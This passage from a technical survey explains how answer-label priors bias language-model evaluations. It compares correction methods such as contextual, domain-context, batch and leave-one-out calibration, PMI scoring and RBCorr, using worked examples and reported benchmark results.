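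Balancing the labels removes majority-label bias but may leave a strong prior in place. Guo and Yuan gave Qwen3.5-9B-Base between 4 and 30 examples labeled "safe" or "unsafe", in four arrangements. The model answered "unsafe" at least 97% of the time in all 24 conditions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also leaned toward "unsafe", but its answers slowly became more balanced as the number of examples grew.

Examples can also reverse a model's prior instead of removing it. One diffusion model leaned toward "safe" without examples. With four or more examples, it answered "unsafe" every time, in all 51 conditions.

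Balancing a prompt by strictly alternating the labels can produce the opposite of recency bias. Guo and Yuan alternated "true" and "false" labels, starting with "true". With an even number of examples, and at least ten, Llama 3 answered "true" 79% to 91% of the time, although the last label was "false". With an odd number, it answered "true" only 28% to 44% of the time, although the last label was "true" and there was one more "true" than "false". Majority-label bias and recency bias both predict more "true" answers in the odd case. Strict alternation gives the model a pattern to copy, and a model that continued the pattern would answer as Llama 3 did, because "true" comes next after an even number of examples and "false" after an odd number.

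### Letter preferences with five examples

For lettered questions, examples usually reduce selection bias but can change which letter the model favours. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-30B avoided "C" without examples and favoured it with five. On MMLU, RStd (the standard deviation of the recalls) fell in 17 of their 20 models when they added five examples, including seven of the nine base models. These are six of the base models:

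| Model | RStd, no examples | RStd, 5 examples | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 8.5 | 4.5 | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-65B | 8.3 | 1.8 | 56.9% | 63.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 12.6 | 35.8% | 44.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 1.9 | 64.0% | 69.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 24.2 | 27.3 | 24.7% | 27.1% |
| Falcon-40B | 6.7 | 8.4 | 51.8% | 55.6% |

Both Falcon base models became more accurate and more biased at the same time, so a rise in accuracy after adding examples doesn't show that the bias has gone.

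Majority-label bias alone probably doesn't explain the change in Llama-30B. Five examples can't be spread evenly over four letters, and Zheng and colleagues used the same examples for every question in a task. But if the letters in the examples determined the new preference, models that saw the same examples should have shifted in the same direction, and no clear pattern appeared even within a model family. The examples probably interact with preferences that already differ between models. A prior measured without examples may therefore be wrong for a prompt that contains them, even in its direction. The reversals from "Yes" to "No" that Bhatt and Ivanova found after adding an instruction and two examples suggest the same problem.

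### Choosing the examples

The obvious starting point is to balance the examples so that each answer is correct equally often. This means an even number of examples for true/false questions, and four or eight for questions with four answer letters. If a test is known to contain mostly false statements, matching the examples to that mix might raise ordinary accuracy, but it would also give the model information about the test's answers. Balanced examples are better for measuring how well the model separates true from false.

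The examples should be in random order, without a long run of one answer at the end or a regular alternation between answers. How often to change the order is less obvious. If the prompt is fixed, the examples add roughly the same bias to every question, which mainly shifts the decision threshold, and a later correction can move it back. Using a new random prompt for each question tends to cancel the overall bias, but it adds noise to each score that no single threshold can remove.

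Averaging the log-odds score over several prompts for the same question reduces this noise. If the effects of the prompts are independent, averaging over m prompts divides the noise's standard deviation by √m. In the invented true/false example, a prior that varied between questions with a standard deviation of 1 limited accuracy to 76.0%. If the choice of prompt caused all that variation, averaging over four prompts would raise the limit to 81.4%, compared with 84.1% without any variation. Averaging can't remove a preference that all the prompts share, such as Qwen's for "unsafe".

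Testing several prompts also reduces the risk of reporting an unusually good result from one of them. In the video experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, accuracy on NExT-QA with a single example ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% over five draws. Accuracy with the best draw was 16.1 points higher than with no examples, but the average gain was 5.9 points and not statistically significant. With four examples, the range fell to 4.2 points when the set with too many "Yes" labels was left out.

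Four to eight examples seem to be enough to show a model the format and the allowed answers. Min and colleagues found a clear benefit with four and little improvement beyond eight, whether the labels were correct or random. On GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues saw no gain from going beyond four randomly labelled examples. The improvement on GSM8K with up to 16 correctly labelled examples suggests that using more makes sense when correct labels are available and the model still has to learn what the answers refer to. More examples don't guarantee stable results, since Zhao and colleagues still saw large differences between sets of 16.

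## Measuring the prior with inputs that contain no question

Balanced examples can leave a prior in place, but one can try to measure it and remove it from the scores. The easiest way is to replace the question with an empty input, keep the rest of the prompt, and look at the probability of each answer. If the empty input gives no reason to prefer one answer, any preference the model shows comes from the prior. This method needs no correct labels and only a few extra runs of the model. It works well on many tasks but can make the scores much worse on others, because a model's preference on an empty question may differ from its preference on a real one.

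### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues call their version contextual calibration. They keep the instruction and any solved examples, and put a content-free input where the question would go. They use three such inputs: "N/A", the word "MASK" in square brackets, and nothing at all. For each one, they take the probabilities of the permitted answers, rescaled to sum to one. The average over the three inputs is the estimated prior π(a). For a real question x, they divide each answer's probability by its prior and choose the largest result:

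answer = argmax_a p(a | x) / π(a)

"Calibrate Before Use" describes a prompt that contains a negative and a positive film review as examples, then "N/A" in place of the next review. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for this input.

An invented true/false question shows how the correction can change an answer:

| Input | "True" | "False" |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "MASK" in brackets | 0.70 | 0.30 |
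| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average of the three | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Real question | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Real question divided by average | 0.87 | 1.40 |

Without the correction the model answers "True", and with it "False". In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

log(0.65/0.35) − log(0.75/0.25) = 0.62 − 1.10 = −0.48

The correction therefore moves the threshold on the log-odds score from 0 to 1.10. With two answers, the corrected answer is "True" whenever "True" is more likely after the real question than after the empty inputs. Here its probability is 75% after the empty inputs and 65% after the question, so the corrected answer is "False".

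Another option is to subtract the average probabilities instead of dividing by them. This gives the same choices when there are two answers, but may not when there are more. Zhao and colleagues found that division worked better for classification, while subtraction worked better for free-text answers, where any of about 50,000 tokens could be the first word.

With no examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9% on AGNews and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia, the two sets of topic questions. On SST-2, GPT-3 gained only about 4 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 gained 22 points on SST-2 but fell from 44.6% to 17.9% on CommitmentBank (CB), a small test of whether a passage supports a claim.

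The choice of empty input matters too. Zhao and colleagues compared nine choices on SST-2 with one example in the prompt and on AGNews with none. All nine beat the uncorrected model, by 2.6 to 12.9 points on SST-2 and by 8.8 to 18.0 on AGNews. The worst choices were "the" on SST-2 and "abc" on AGNews. Random strings of letters did about as well as "N/A" or better.

### Random words from the task

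"N/A" isn't entirely free of content. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" on sentiment tasks left the model biased toward "positive", and that a longer string of "N/A"s made the bias worse. Using a single random English word gave better results overall.

They also found that the prior can depend on the subject matter. When GPT-J had to label tweets "neutral" or "hate", it showed no preference on random English words, but on random words taken from the tweets it gave "hate" a probability of 95%, or log-odds of 2.9. If "N/A" behaved like the random English words, a correction based on it would leave almost all of that bias in place.

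Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore builds its empty inputs from the task's own vocabulary. It draws random words from the unlabelled test texts, as many as an average text contains, and averages the answer probabilities over 20 such draws. The division is the same as before. Fifty unlabelled texts were enough for a good estimate. The table shows average macro-F1 on three sets of tweets (hate, irony and offensive language), where this kind of bias was strong in GPT-J:

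| Model | Examples | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, contextual calibration greatly lowered both models' scores. GPT-J's 30.9 is about what a model scores by always giving the same answer, so the correction probably made it give the same answer to most questions.

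Random words could also overestimate the prior. A single slur may be enough to make a model answer "hate", and nearly every random draw from the tweets may contain one, although many real tweets don't. Fei and colleagues also avoided the subject-matter bias by replacing the label names with "X" and "Y", but the original names gave better results after domain-context calibration.

### Surface form competition

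Another problem arises when an evaluator scores the full text of each option. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, and little to "Whirlpool bath", even though both express the same idea. The paper calls this surface form competition, because different wordings of one answer have to share its probability.

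A prior on letters favours the same letter across questions, so one can measure it once. Surface form competition depends on how many other ways there are to word an option, so it varies between options and between questions. It hardly affects letters, because one can add the probabilities of "A" with and without a leading space, but one can't do the same for an option like "whirlpool bath" because nobody can list every way of saying it.

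Holtzman and colleagues correct for it with a score called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI):

score(a) = log P(a | question) − log P(a | short task prompt)

The normalization for common phrases in the first section is similar but gives the option no context at all. Holtzman and colleagues found that such estimates varied wildly, so they keep a short piece of the prompt, such as "because" when the task is to find a cause. Suppose that "Puddle" has a probability of 1% after the question and 0.1% after the short prompt, while "Whirlpool bath" has 0.2% and 0.001%. "Puddle" is five times as likely as "Whirlpool bath" after the question. But PMI scoring compares each option's probability after the question with its probability after the short prompt, and it picks "Whirlpool bath" because that ratio is 200, compared with 10 for "Puddle".

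When the answers are always "True" and "False", PMI scoring is just contextual calibration with the short prompt as the only empty input. With full texts, each option gets its own correction. These are zero-shot results for the largest GPT-3:

| Test | Highest probability | Average log-probability per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
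| ARC-Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many correct answers in ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, are stock phrases, such as the usual account of how clouds form. PMI scoring lowers the scores of these phrases because they are common. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the natural continuation of a passage, so the likelihood of the text itself is part of the evidence.

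To test whether competition explained the gains, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test about causes and effects. The model scored "the man broke his toe" after each possible cause, instead of scoring possible endings to "The man broke his toe because". This made the scored text the same for every option, so the options' wordings no longer competed. Averaged over eight models, ordinary probability scored 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while PMI scored 74.8% on the originals. These published scores contradict the paper's claim that ordinary probability did slightly better on average on the reversed questions than PMI did on the originals. The experiment leaves most of PMI's gain unexplained, though competition could still matter, since reversing a sentence may make it harder in other ways.

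Prompt wording can matter as much as a correction. On AGNews, the largest GPT-3 scored 75.4% without correction in Holtzman and colleagues' tests. Zhao and colleagues started from 43.9% and reached a slightly lower 73.9% with contextual calibration.

### When the options get more of the probability

If competition from unlisted wordings lowers accuracy, a prompt that moves probability onto the listed options should raise it. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested this on six models in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They added up the probabilities of the listed options. The remaining probability limits how much unlisted wordings can compete. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has 55% and "Puddle" has 35%. Even if synonyms of "Puddle" held the remaining 10%, adding it to "Puddle" would not change the answer.

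When the prompt listed the options with letters and included one solved example, all six models put nearly all the probability on the options. Accuracy rose for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were trained further after pretraining. But two base models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 called curie, were most accurate when the prompt contained only the question, even though the options then got the least probability. Across prompts for MMLU, the rank correlation between probability on the options and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and −0.84 for curie.

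The reason seems to be that a prompt can raise the probability of all the options together. On MMLU, showing the models the list of options without the question raised the options' total probability from 0% to 67% on average, but accuracy only from 24% to 30%. Then adding the question raised the total by just 3 points but accuracy by 12. The answer depends on how the probability is divided among the options. The poor results with letters in curie and OPT 30B don't prove that extra probability on the options is harmful, since those models may have failed to connect letters with options.

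PMI scoring always improved accuracy when the options were not in the prompt, but when they were, it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators give base models only the question and apply PMI scoring. This advice probably doesn't hold for newer base models. Mistral-7B, for example, did far better answering with letters than with full option texts in tests by Biderman and colleagues.

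### Counting choices on null prompts

Some commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of their answers. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, count choices instead. They give a model a list of options containing only randomly generated letters and tell it that it must pick one. They run thousands of these null prompts and estimate position bias from the share of choices at each place in the list. A precise estimate takes many prompts, since even with 1,000, a share of 25% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The shares can also exaggerate a mild preference if the model always returns its most probable answer.

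Jeong and colleagues don't use the shares to correct the model's scores. They use them to decide where to put the correct answer, so the method needs the answer key. If p_i is the share for place i, the correct answer goes there with probability

q_i = (1/p_i) / Σ_j (1/p_j)

Suppose the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. SCOPE then puts the correct answer in these positions 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time, and a model that ignored the content would score 19.2%. Jeong and colleagues state as a theorem that this score is exactly 25%, but their proof shows only that it can't be higher. Placing the answers at random gives exactly 25% whatever the model's bias. SCOPE therefore penalizes a biased model, whereas random placement would be neutral.

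The penalty also falls on questions that the model could otherwise answer. When Jeong and colleagues put the correct MMLU answers only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku seldom chose, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. They attribute the drop to the removal of lucky guesses, but some of it probably comes from questions where the model's position bias outweighed its evidence for the right option. Null prompts seem more useful than the placement rule for measuring knowledge, but the shares they give are still preferences on prompts without a real question.

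### When the empty question misleads

Subtracting a prior estimated from empty inputs does the most harm when the model strongly prefers one answer on those inputs but has little bias on real questions. In the invented true/false example, subtracting an estimate k helps only if k is between 0 and 2b, where b is the prior on real questions. If b is 2, an estimate of only 1 still raises accuracy from 57.9% to 73.9%. If b is 0.5, an estimate of 2 lowers accuracy from 81.2% to 65.1%.

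This may have happened in Bhatt and Ivanova's February 2026 comparison. They applied contextual calibration to the base model Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version, using prompts with an instruction and two examples. Bias here is total variation distance, and all the datasets are balanced. In SNLI and MNLI, the model chooses among three answers to whether one sentence follows from another.

| Questions | Base: accuracy before | Base: change in points | Base: bias before | Base: bias after | Tuned: change in points |
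|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (yes/no) | 74.2% | +11.8 | 0.20 | 0.02 | +3.2 |
| bAbI (yes/no) | 59.0% | +11.8 | 0.41 | 0.29 | +2.8 |
| COMPS (yes/no) | 79.0% | +6.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | −0.1 |
| EWoK (yes/no) | 65.9% | +6.6 | 0.31 | 0.03 | +0.7 |
| SNLI | 49.0% | +11.7 | 0.33 | 0.30 | +1.2 |
| MNLI | 49.2% | +8.7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | +4.4 |
| MMLU humanities | 52.5% | −10.0 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.3 |
| MMLU other | 68.3% | −9.5 | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.7 |
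| MMLU social science | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.04 | 0.39 | −1.0 |
| MMLU STEM | 52.1% | −10.5 | 0.15 | 0.52 | −1.7 |

On arithmetic, the correction removed nearly all the bias. On bAbI it was too weak. After correction, the base model still got about 99% of the questions right when its favoured answer was correct, but only 42% of the others. On the four MMLU groups, the base model had little bias before correction and a large one afterwards. If a single letter accounts for all the excess in the humanities group, the corrected model chose that letter 78% of the time. The empty inputs are the problem, rather than correction itself, because batch calibration and RBCorr, which estimate the prior from real questions, changed accuracy on these groups by less than a point.

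The MMLU losses might occur because two examples can show at most two of the four answer letters, whereas they can show both "Yes" and "No". On an empty question, a base model may mostly repeat the letters it has just seen. Suppose it gives B and C 47% each and A and D 3% each. On a real question, it gives B 70%, C 12%, A 10% and D 8%. Dividing by the estimated prior gives 1.5 for B and 3.3 for A, so the correction changes the answer to A even though the model strongly favoured B. Checking this explanation would require the answer probabilities on the empty prompts.

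An empty question can also have a sensible answer. *Task Calibration* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a true-or-false question about whether one text entails another. With "N/A" in place of both texts, the question becomes whether "N/A" entails "N/A". A model that answers "true" may be reasoning correctly, but contextual calibration would treat the answer as bias.

Li and colleagues tested contextual calibration without examples on 13 datasets. It raised the scores of Mistral-7B-Instruct on 11 of them and of Llama-2-7B-chat on 12, mostly by a few points. It lowered nine of the scores of a third tuned model, Phi-3-mini, and raised only three. The worst case was again CB, where accuracy fell from 39.3% to 10.7%. Holtzman and colleagues report 8.9% on CB for a method that ignores the question, so Phi-3-mini may have given the rarest answer almost every time.

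An evaluator can catch many such failures without labels for individual questions. If the corrected answers on a balanced test are more lopsided than the original ones, that is a sign that the estimate is wrong. This happened on all four MMLU groups. The check is less informative about smaller changes. On MNLI, the base model gained 8.7 points while its bias stayed the same, possibly because the correction replaced one neglected answer with another.

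## Measuring the prior on a set of real questions

A model's preference on "N/A" can differ from its preference on real questions, so one can estimate the prior from real questions instead. If a set contains as many true statements as false ones, the evidence for and against "True" should roughly cancel in the average score, leaving the prior. If one answer is correct more often than the other, the average also reflects that imbalance, and subtracting it can make the scores much worse.

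### Subtracting the average

Run the model on M questions with the prompt that the test will use, and average the log-probability of each answer a:

m(a) = (1/M) Σ_i log p(a | x_i)

Then subtract this average on every question x and choose the largest result:

answer = argmax_a [log p(a | x) − m(a)]

With two answers, the correction moves the threshold from 0 to the average log-odds score. Suppose four statements score 3.2, 2.6, 1.4 and 0.8. Without the correction, all four count as true. Their average is 2.0, so with the correction only the first two count as true.

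Each question's score contributes to its own threshold, but this doesn't affect the answers. Subtracting the average of all M scores gives (M − 1)/M times the result of subtracting the average of the other scores, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which answer is chosen.

### Batch calibration

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) takes the average over the test questions themselves, without using the correct answers. The method needs no extra runs of the model. One can compute the average after running the model on the whole test, as in the paper's experiments, or update it as each new batch of questions arrives.

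The correction has been described both as dividing by the average probability and as subtracting the average log-probability, but these aren't equivalent. If "True" has a probability of 99% on one question and 50% on another, the average probability of 74.5% gives a log-odds threshold of 1.07, while averaging the log-odds gives 2.30. A few very confident answers can therefore shift the log version much more.

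They tested the method on Google's PaLM 2 models with 13 classification tests and one solved example per answer in the prompt. One of the alternatives was prototypical calibration, which fits a cluster to the scores for each answer and draws the boundary between the clusters. These are the average accuracies:

| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4% | 77.8% |
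| Domain-context calibration | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Prototypical calibration | 67.7% | 76.1% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

About 10 unlabelled questions were enough for good results. The invented true/false example shows why so few can be enough. Accuracy changes slowly near the best threshold, because a small shift corrects about as many statements of one kind as it misclassifies of the other. With ten statements drawn at random from a balanced test, the estimated prior has a standard error of about 0.45, which lowers accuracy by 2.2 points on average. With 100 statements, the loss is about 0.2 points. Both losses are small compared with the 26 points lost to a prior of 2.

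### RBCorr

Bhatt and Ivanova subtract the same kind of average in RBCorr, but they choose the questions so that each answer is correct equally often. They need labels to choose the questions but don't use them in the rest of the calculation. They tried sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, drawing 100 sets of each size, and found that 100 questions gave stable results and larger sets added little. They then scored the model on the remaining questions.

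The table shows their results for the base model Llama 3.1 8B, with an instruction and two examples in the prompt. Bias is total variation distance. The last four rows are the MMLU groups.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Change, batch calibration | Change, RBCorr | Bias before | Bias after RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | +12.1 | +12.4 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| bAbI | 59.0% | +26.5 | +28.9 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
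| COMPS | 79.0% | +8.5 | +8.0 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| EWoK | 65.9% | +6.0 | +6.6 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| SNLI | 49.0% | +4.3 | +5.4 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| MNLI | 49.2% | +8.8 | +9.9 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Humanities | 52.5% | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Other | 68.3% | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Social science | 69.7% | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| STEM | 52.1% | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

RBCorr removed nearly all the bias on the yes/no questions. It also narrowed the instruction-tuned version's lead over the base model, from 27.6 points to 0.8 on bAbI and from 9.1 to 3.0 on EWoK. On arithmetic, the base model moved ahead, scoring 86.6% against 84.6%. Most of the apparent benefit of tuning on these questions therefore came from a difference in bias.

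The two corrections gave similar results, but this comparison is weak evidence about whether choosing balanced questions matters. All the datasets were balanced, so an ordinary batch of test questions was nearly balanced too. The small differences may come from the running average that Bhatt and Ivanova used for batch calibration, which is noisier for the earliest questions. Contextual calibration did clearly better than both corrections only on SNLI, with a gain of 11.7 points.

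### Why the gain varies

Because accuracy is nearly flat around the best threshold, removing a small prior gains almost nothing. In the invented example with balanced statements, accuracy without correction depends on the prior as follows:

| Prior b | Bias | Accuracy at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 81.2% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 73.9% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 57.9% |

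Doubling a small prior roughly quadruples the loss, from 0.7 points at 0.25 to 2.9 at 0.5. This fits the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which gained most on bAbI, where it was most biased. It gained almost nothing on MMLU, where its bias was at most 0.15, and on the social science questions the bias even rose slightly. With 25 calibration questions per letter, the error in the estimate can be larger than a very small prior.

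The gain also depends on how well the scores separate the two answers, since a better threshold can't add information that the scores don't contain. On EWoK, the model was more biased than on COMPS but gained less. To check this explanation, we can fit the invented example's prior and separation to the model's uncorrected accuracies on "Yes" and "No" questions. The fitted example predicts corrected accuracies of 87% on COMPS (actual 87.0%), 80% on arithmetic (actual 86.6%) and 76% on EWoK (actual 72.5%). Its predictions are roughly right but can be off by several points.

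Subtracting the average score doesn't always even out the answers, even on a balanced test. If 80% of the scores are near 3 and the rest are near −2, the average is about 2, and 80% of the answers are still "True" after the correction. Subtracting the median would split them evenly. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked two instruction-tuned models whether short extracts from computer logs showed an anomaly, using equal numbers of normal and anomalous extracts. Neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently made the answers more balanced across their prompts. Lopsided scores like these are one possible reason.

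### When one answer is correct more often

Suppose that 90% of the statements in the invented example are true, and that the prior is still 2. True statements score 3 on average and false ones score 1, so the average over the whole test is

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

The extra 0.8 comes from the mix of statements and has nothing to do with the model's preference for "True". More generally, if a share q of the statements is true, the average is b + (2q − 1). These are the results with different thresholds:

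| Threshold | True statements correct | False statements correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 99.9% | 15.9% | 91.5% | 57.9% |
| 2.8 (average score) | 57.9% | 96.4% | 61.8% | 77.2% |
| 2 (the prior) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.9 (best accuracy on this mix) | 98.2% | 46.1% | 93.0% | 72.1% |

Subtracting the average lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 30 points, because the model now labels 42% of the true statements false. Balanced accuracy still rises by 19 points, since a threshold of 2.8 is closer to the prior than 0 is. The right threshold would raise it by another 7 points.

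The effect of subtracting the average score on ordinary accuracy depends on which answer is more common. If only 10% of the statements were true, the model's preference for "True" would limit its uncorrected accuracy to 24.3%. The average score would be 1.2, and subtracting it would raise accuracy to 61.8%. The error in the estimated prior would be as large as before, but accuracy would rise because the model's preference would no longer match the more common answer.

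Subtracting the average still works well when the numbers of true and false statements are slightly unequal. With 60% true statements, it raises accuracy from 66.3% to 82.7%, close to the 84.1% reached with the right threshold. In this example, the correction starts to lower ordinary accuracy when about 73% of the statements are true.

Subtracting the average score can reduce accuracy more for a more capable model, because an uneven mix of true and false statements moves the average further when the gap between their scores is wider. If the average scores of true and false statements were 4 apart instead of 2, the right threshold would give 97.7% accuracy, but subtracting the average would give 69.0% with 90% true statements.

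Zhou and colleagues report some results that may show this problem. Without examples in the prompt, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy by only about a point, from 63.0% to 64.1%. It gained 10 points on one set of entailment questions (ANLI-R1) but lost accuracy on four other tests:

| Test | No correction | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CB | 85.7% | 67.9% |
| MRPC | 69.1% | 65.0% |
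| QQP | 60.2% | 56.2% |
| BoolQ | 86.5% | 84.0% |

All four datasets have uneven answer keys. CB has only 56 questions, and its rarest answer is correct for about five of them, so evening out the average scores pushes the model toward an answer that is rarely correct. But the imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the same correction raised the same model's accuracy on CB from 45.7% to 78.2% and on QQP from 63.9% to 71.5% when the prompt included one example per answer. The examples may have created a larger bias, so that removing it helped more than the uneven answers hurt. The losses without examples also come from a single run.

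### Averaging within each answer first

If labels are available, we can correct for an uneven mix of true and false statements by averaging the scores of each group separately and then taking the mean of the two averages. In the example, this gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is exactly the prior, whatever the share of true statements.

Reif and Schwartz use this idea in leave-one-out calibration, which uses the examples already in the prompt as its labelled questions. They remove one example so that the model can't copy its label, ask the model that question with the other examples in the prompt, and record the probability of each answer. They repeat this for every example, average the probabilities over the examples that share a label, and then average those results across labels. As in contextual calibration, they divide the model's answer probabilities by this final average.

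Removing an example also makes its label rarer in the prompt. This could bias the estimate, but in a balanced prompt the effects of removing "True" and "False" examples should largely cancel. Reif and Schwartz also found that on 197 tasks with two possible answers, using eight examples in the prompt, bias didn't rise notably until more than 75% of the examples had the same label.

They compared the corrections on 279 tasks with ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families, half of them base models. Besides the average probabilities, they measured how unevenly accuracy was spread over the answers, by dividing the standard deviation of the recalls by overall accuracy. On a balanced test with two answers, a model that always gives the same answer scores 1 on this measure. With zero or two examples, the base models scored around 0.9 and the tuned models at least 0.6. Eight examples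 lowered the score to about 0.4, and further examples hardly helped.

Contextual calibration barely improved accuracy and substantially increased the bias of tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped with few examples, but mostly failed on tuned models given eight or more. With eight or 16 examples, leave-one-out calibration beat both methods by a wide margin on accuracy and bias. It was nearly as accurate as lightly fine-tuning the model on 16 further labelled examples, and left less bias.

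Considerable unevenness still remained. Some of it may come from noise, since a balanced prompt with eight examples provides only four questions for each of two answers. If the prior varies between questions, no fixed correction would remove it. The measure also doesn't isolate a preference for an answer. If false statements in a test are harder to recognize than true ones, the recalls will differ even in a model without a prior.

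### If the balance is unknown

Anyone with a test's answer key can draw a balanced sample of its questions, as Bhatt and Ivanova do. When most of the questions have no labels, the best solution is to write them in pairs so that exactly one of each pair is true, as COMPS does by changing one noun. The average over complete pairs is then balanced even if nobody has recorded which statements are true. Swapping a noun is safer than adding "not", because negation can itself change how a model uses "Yes" and "No".

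If the questions already exist, labelling a small random sample is usually enough to estimate the prior. In the example with 90% true statements, a sample of 100 would contain about 90 true and 10 false ones. Averaging within each group gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.17, and an error of that size would lower balanced accuracy by less than half a point.

One can also fit two clusters to the unlabelled scores to estimate, in principle, both the prior and the balance. Prototypical calibration attempts this, but in tests by Zhou and colleagues it needed more than 500 questions to become stable and sometimes failed badly. It lowered PaLM 2-L's average accuracy on BoolQ from 90.0% to 64.4%. In the invented example, the scores of true and false statements overlap so much that they form a single peak, which makes two clusters hard to find.

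The correction can also use a rough guess at the balance of correct answers. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) reweights the answers until their average probabilities match a stated balance. On SNLI, this raised an instruction-tuned model's average accuracy over many choices of prompt and answer words from 45.2% to 78.5%. Choosing the weights with the correct labels gave only slightly more, 79.4%. *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues, 2023) also adapts the prior using a few unlabelled questions, and reports better results than with the uncorrected model.

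*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) matches the proportions of predicted answers, rather than the average probabilities, to the stated balance. With two answers, the method ranks the statements by log-odds and labels the stated share true, starting from the top. In the example with 90% true statements, correctly guessing that share gives an accuracy of 92.2% and a balanced accuracy of 78.4%. Guessing 80% lowers accuracy to 86.2% but raises balanced accuracy to 84.0%.

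Shin and colleagues state as a theorem that a correct balance gives a well-calibrated model the best possible predictions, but the example contradicts this, since a threshold of 0.9 reaches 93.0%. When the two kinds of statement overlap, the most accurate set of answers contains the common answer more often than the test does. Shin and colleagues also give a bound showing that a small error in the stated balance has a limited effect on how answers are assigned.

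These methods adapt the answers to the test's mix, which isn't the same as removing the prior. A version of batch calibration that uses labels also adapts them to the mix. Zhou and colleagues multiply the average by a strength γ before subtracting it, and choose γ to maximize accuracy on 128 labelled questions per answer. With two answers, this is equivalent to choosing the threshold from labelled data. In the 90% example, the best γ for ordinary accuracy is 0.32, while removing the prior requires 0.71. On their 13 tests, tuning γ raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%, with the largest gains on CB and MRPC.

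An evaluator who wants to know how well a model separates true from false should estimate the prior and report balanced accuracy. If there are no labels for estimating the prior, showing how the results change over a plausible range of balances of true and false statements is more informative than assuming an even split. The corrected answers can't confirm that assumption, because they can look balanced when the test isn't. In the 90% example, subtracting the average makes 52.5% of the answers "True".

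### Using one correction elsewhere

Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a model's prior can be measured once and reused, using 12 models, ten datasets and up to three prompt formats. They estimated a correction from 500 questions in one setting and applied it in another that differed only in the dataset, the model or the prompt. They transferred corrections only between models of the same family and between datasets with the same kind of answers. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction from a correction measured in the new setting.

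| What changed | Transfers tested | Successful | Average change in accuracy, all transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 points |

The low success rates probably exaggerate how much priors differ. Given the design, between 43% and 47% of the transfers in each row involved MMLU questions. On those questions, even a correction measured in the same setting did almost nothing for Llama 3.1 8B with few-shot prompts, and whether a transferred correction keeps 80% of a gain that small is largely a matter of chance.

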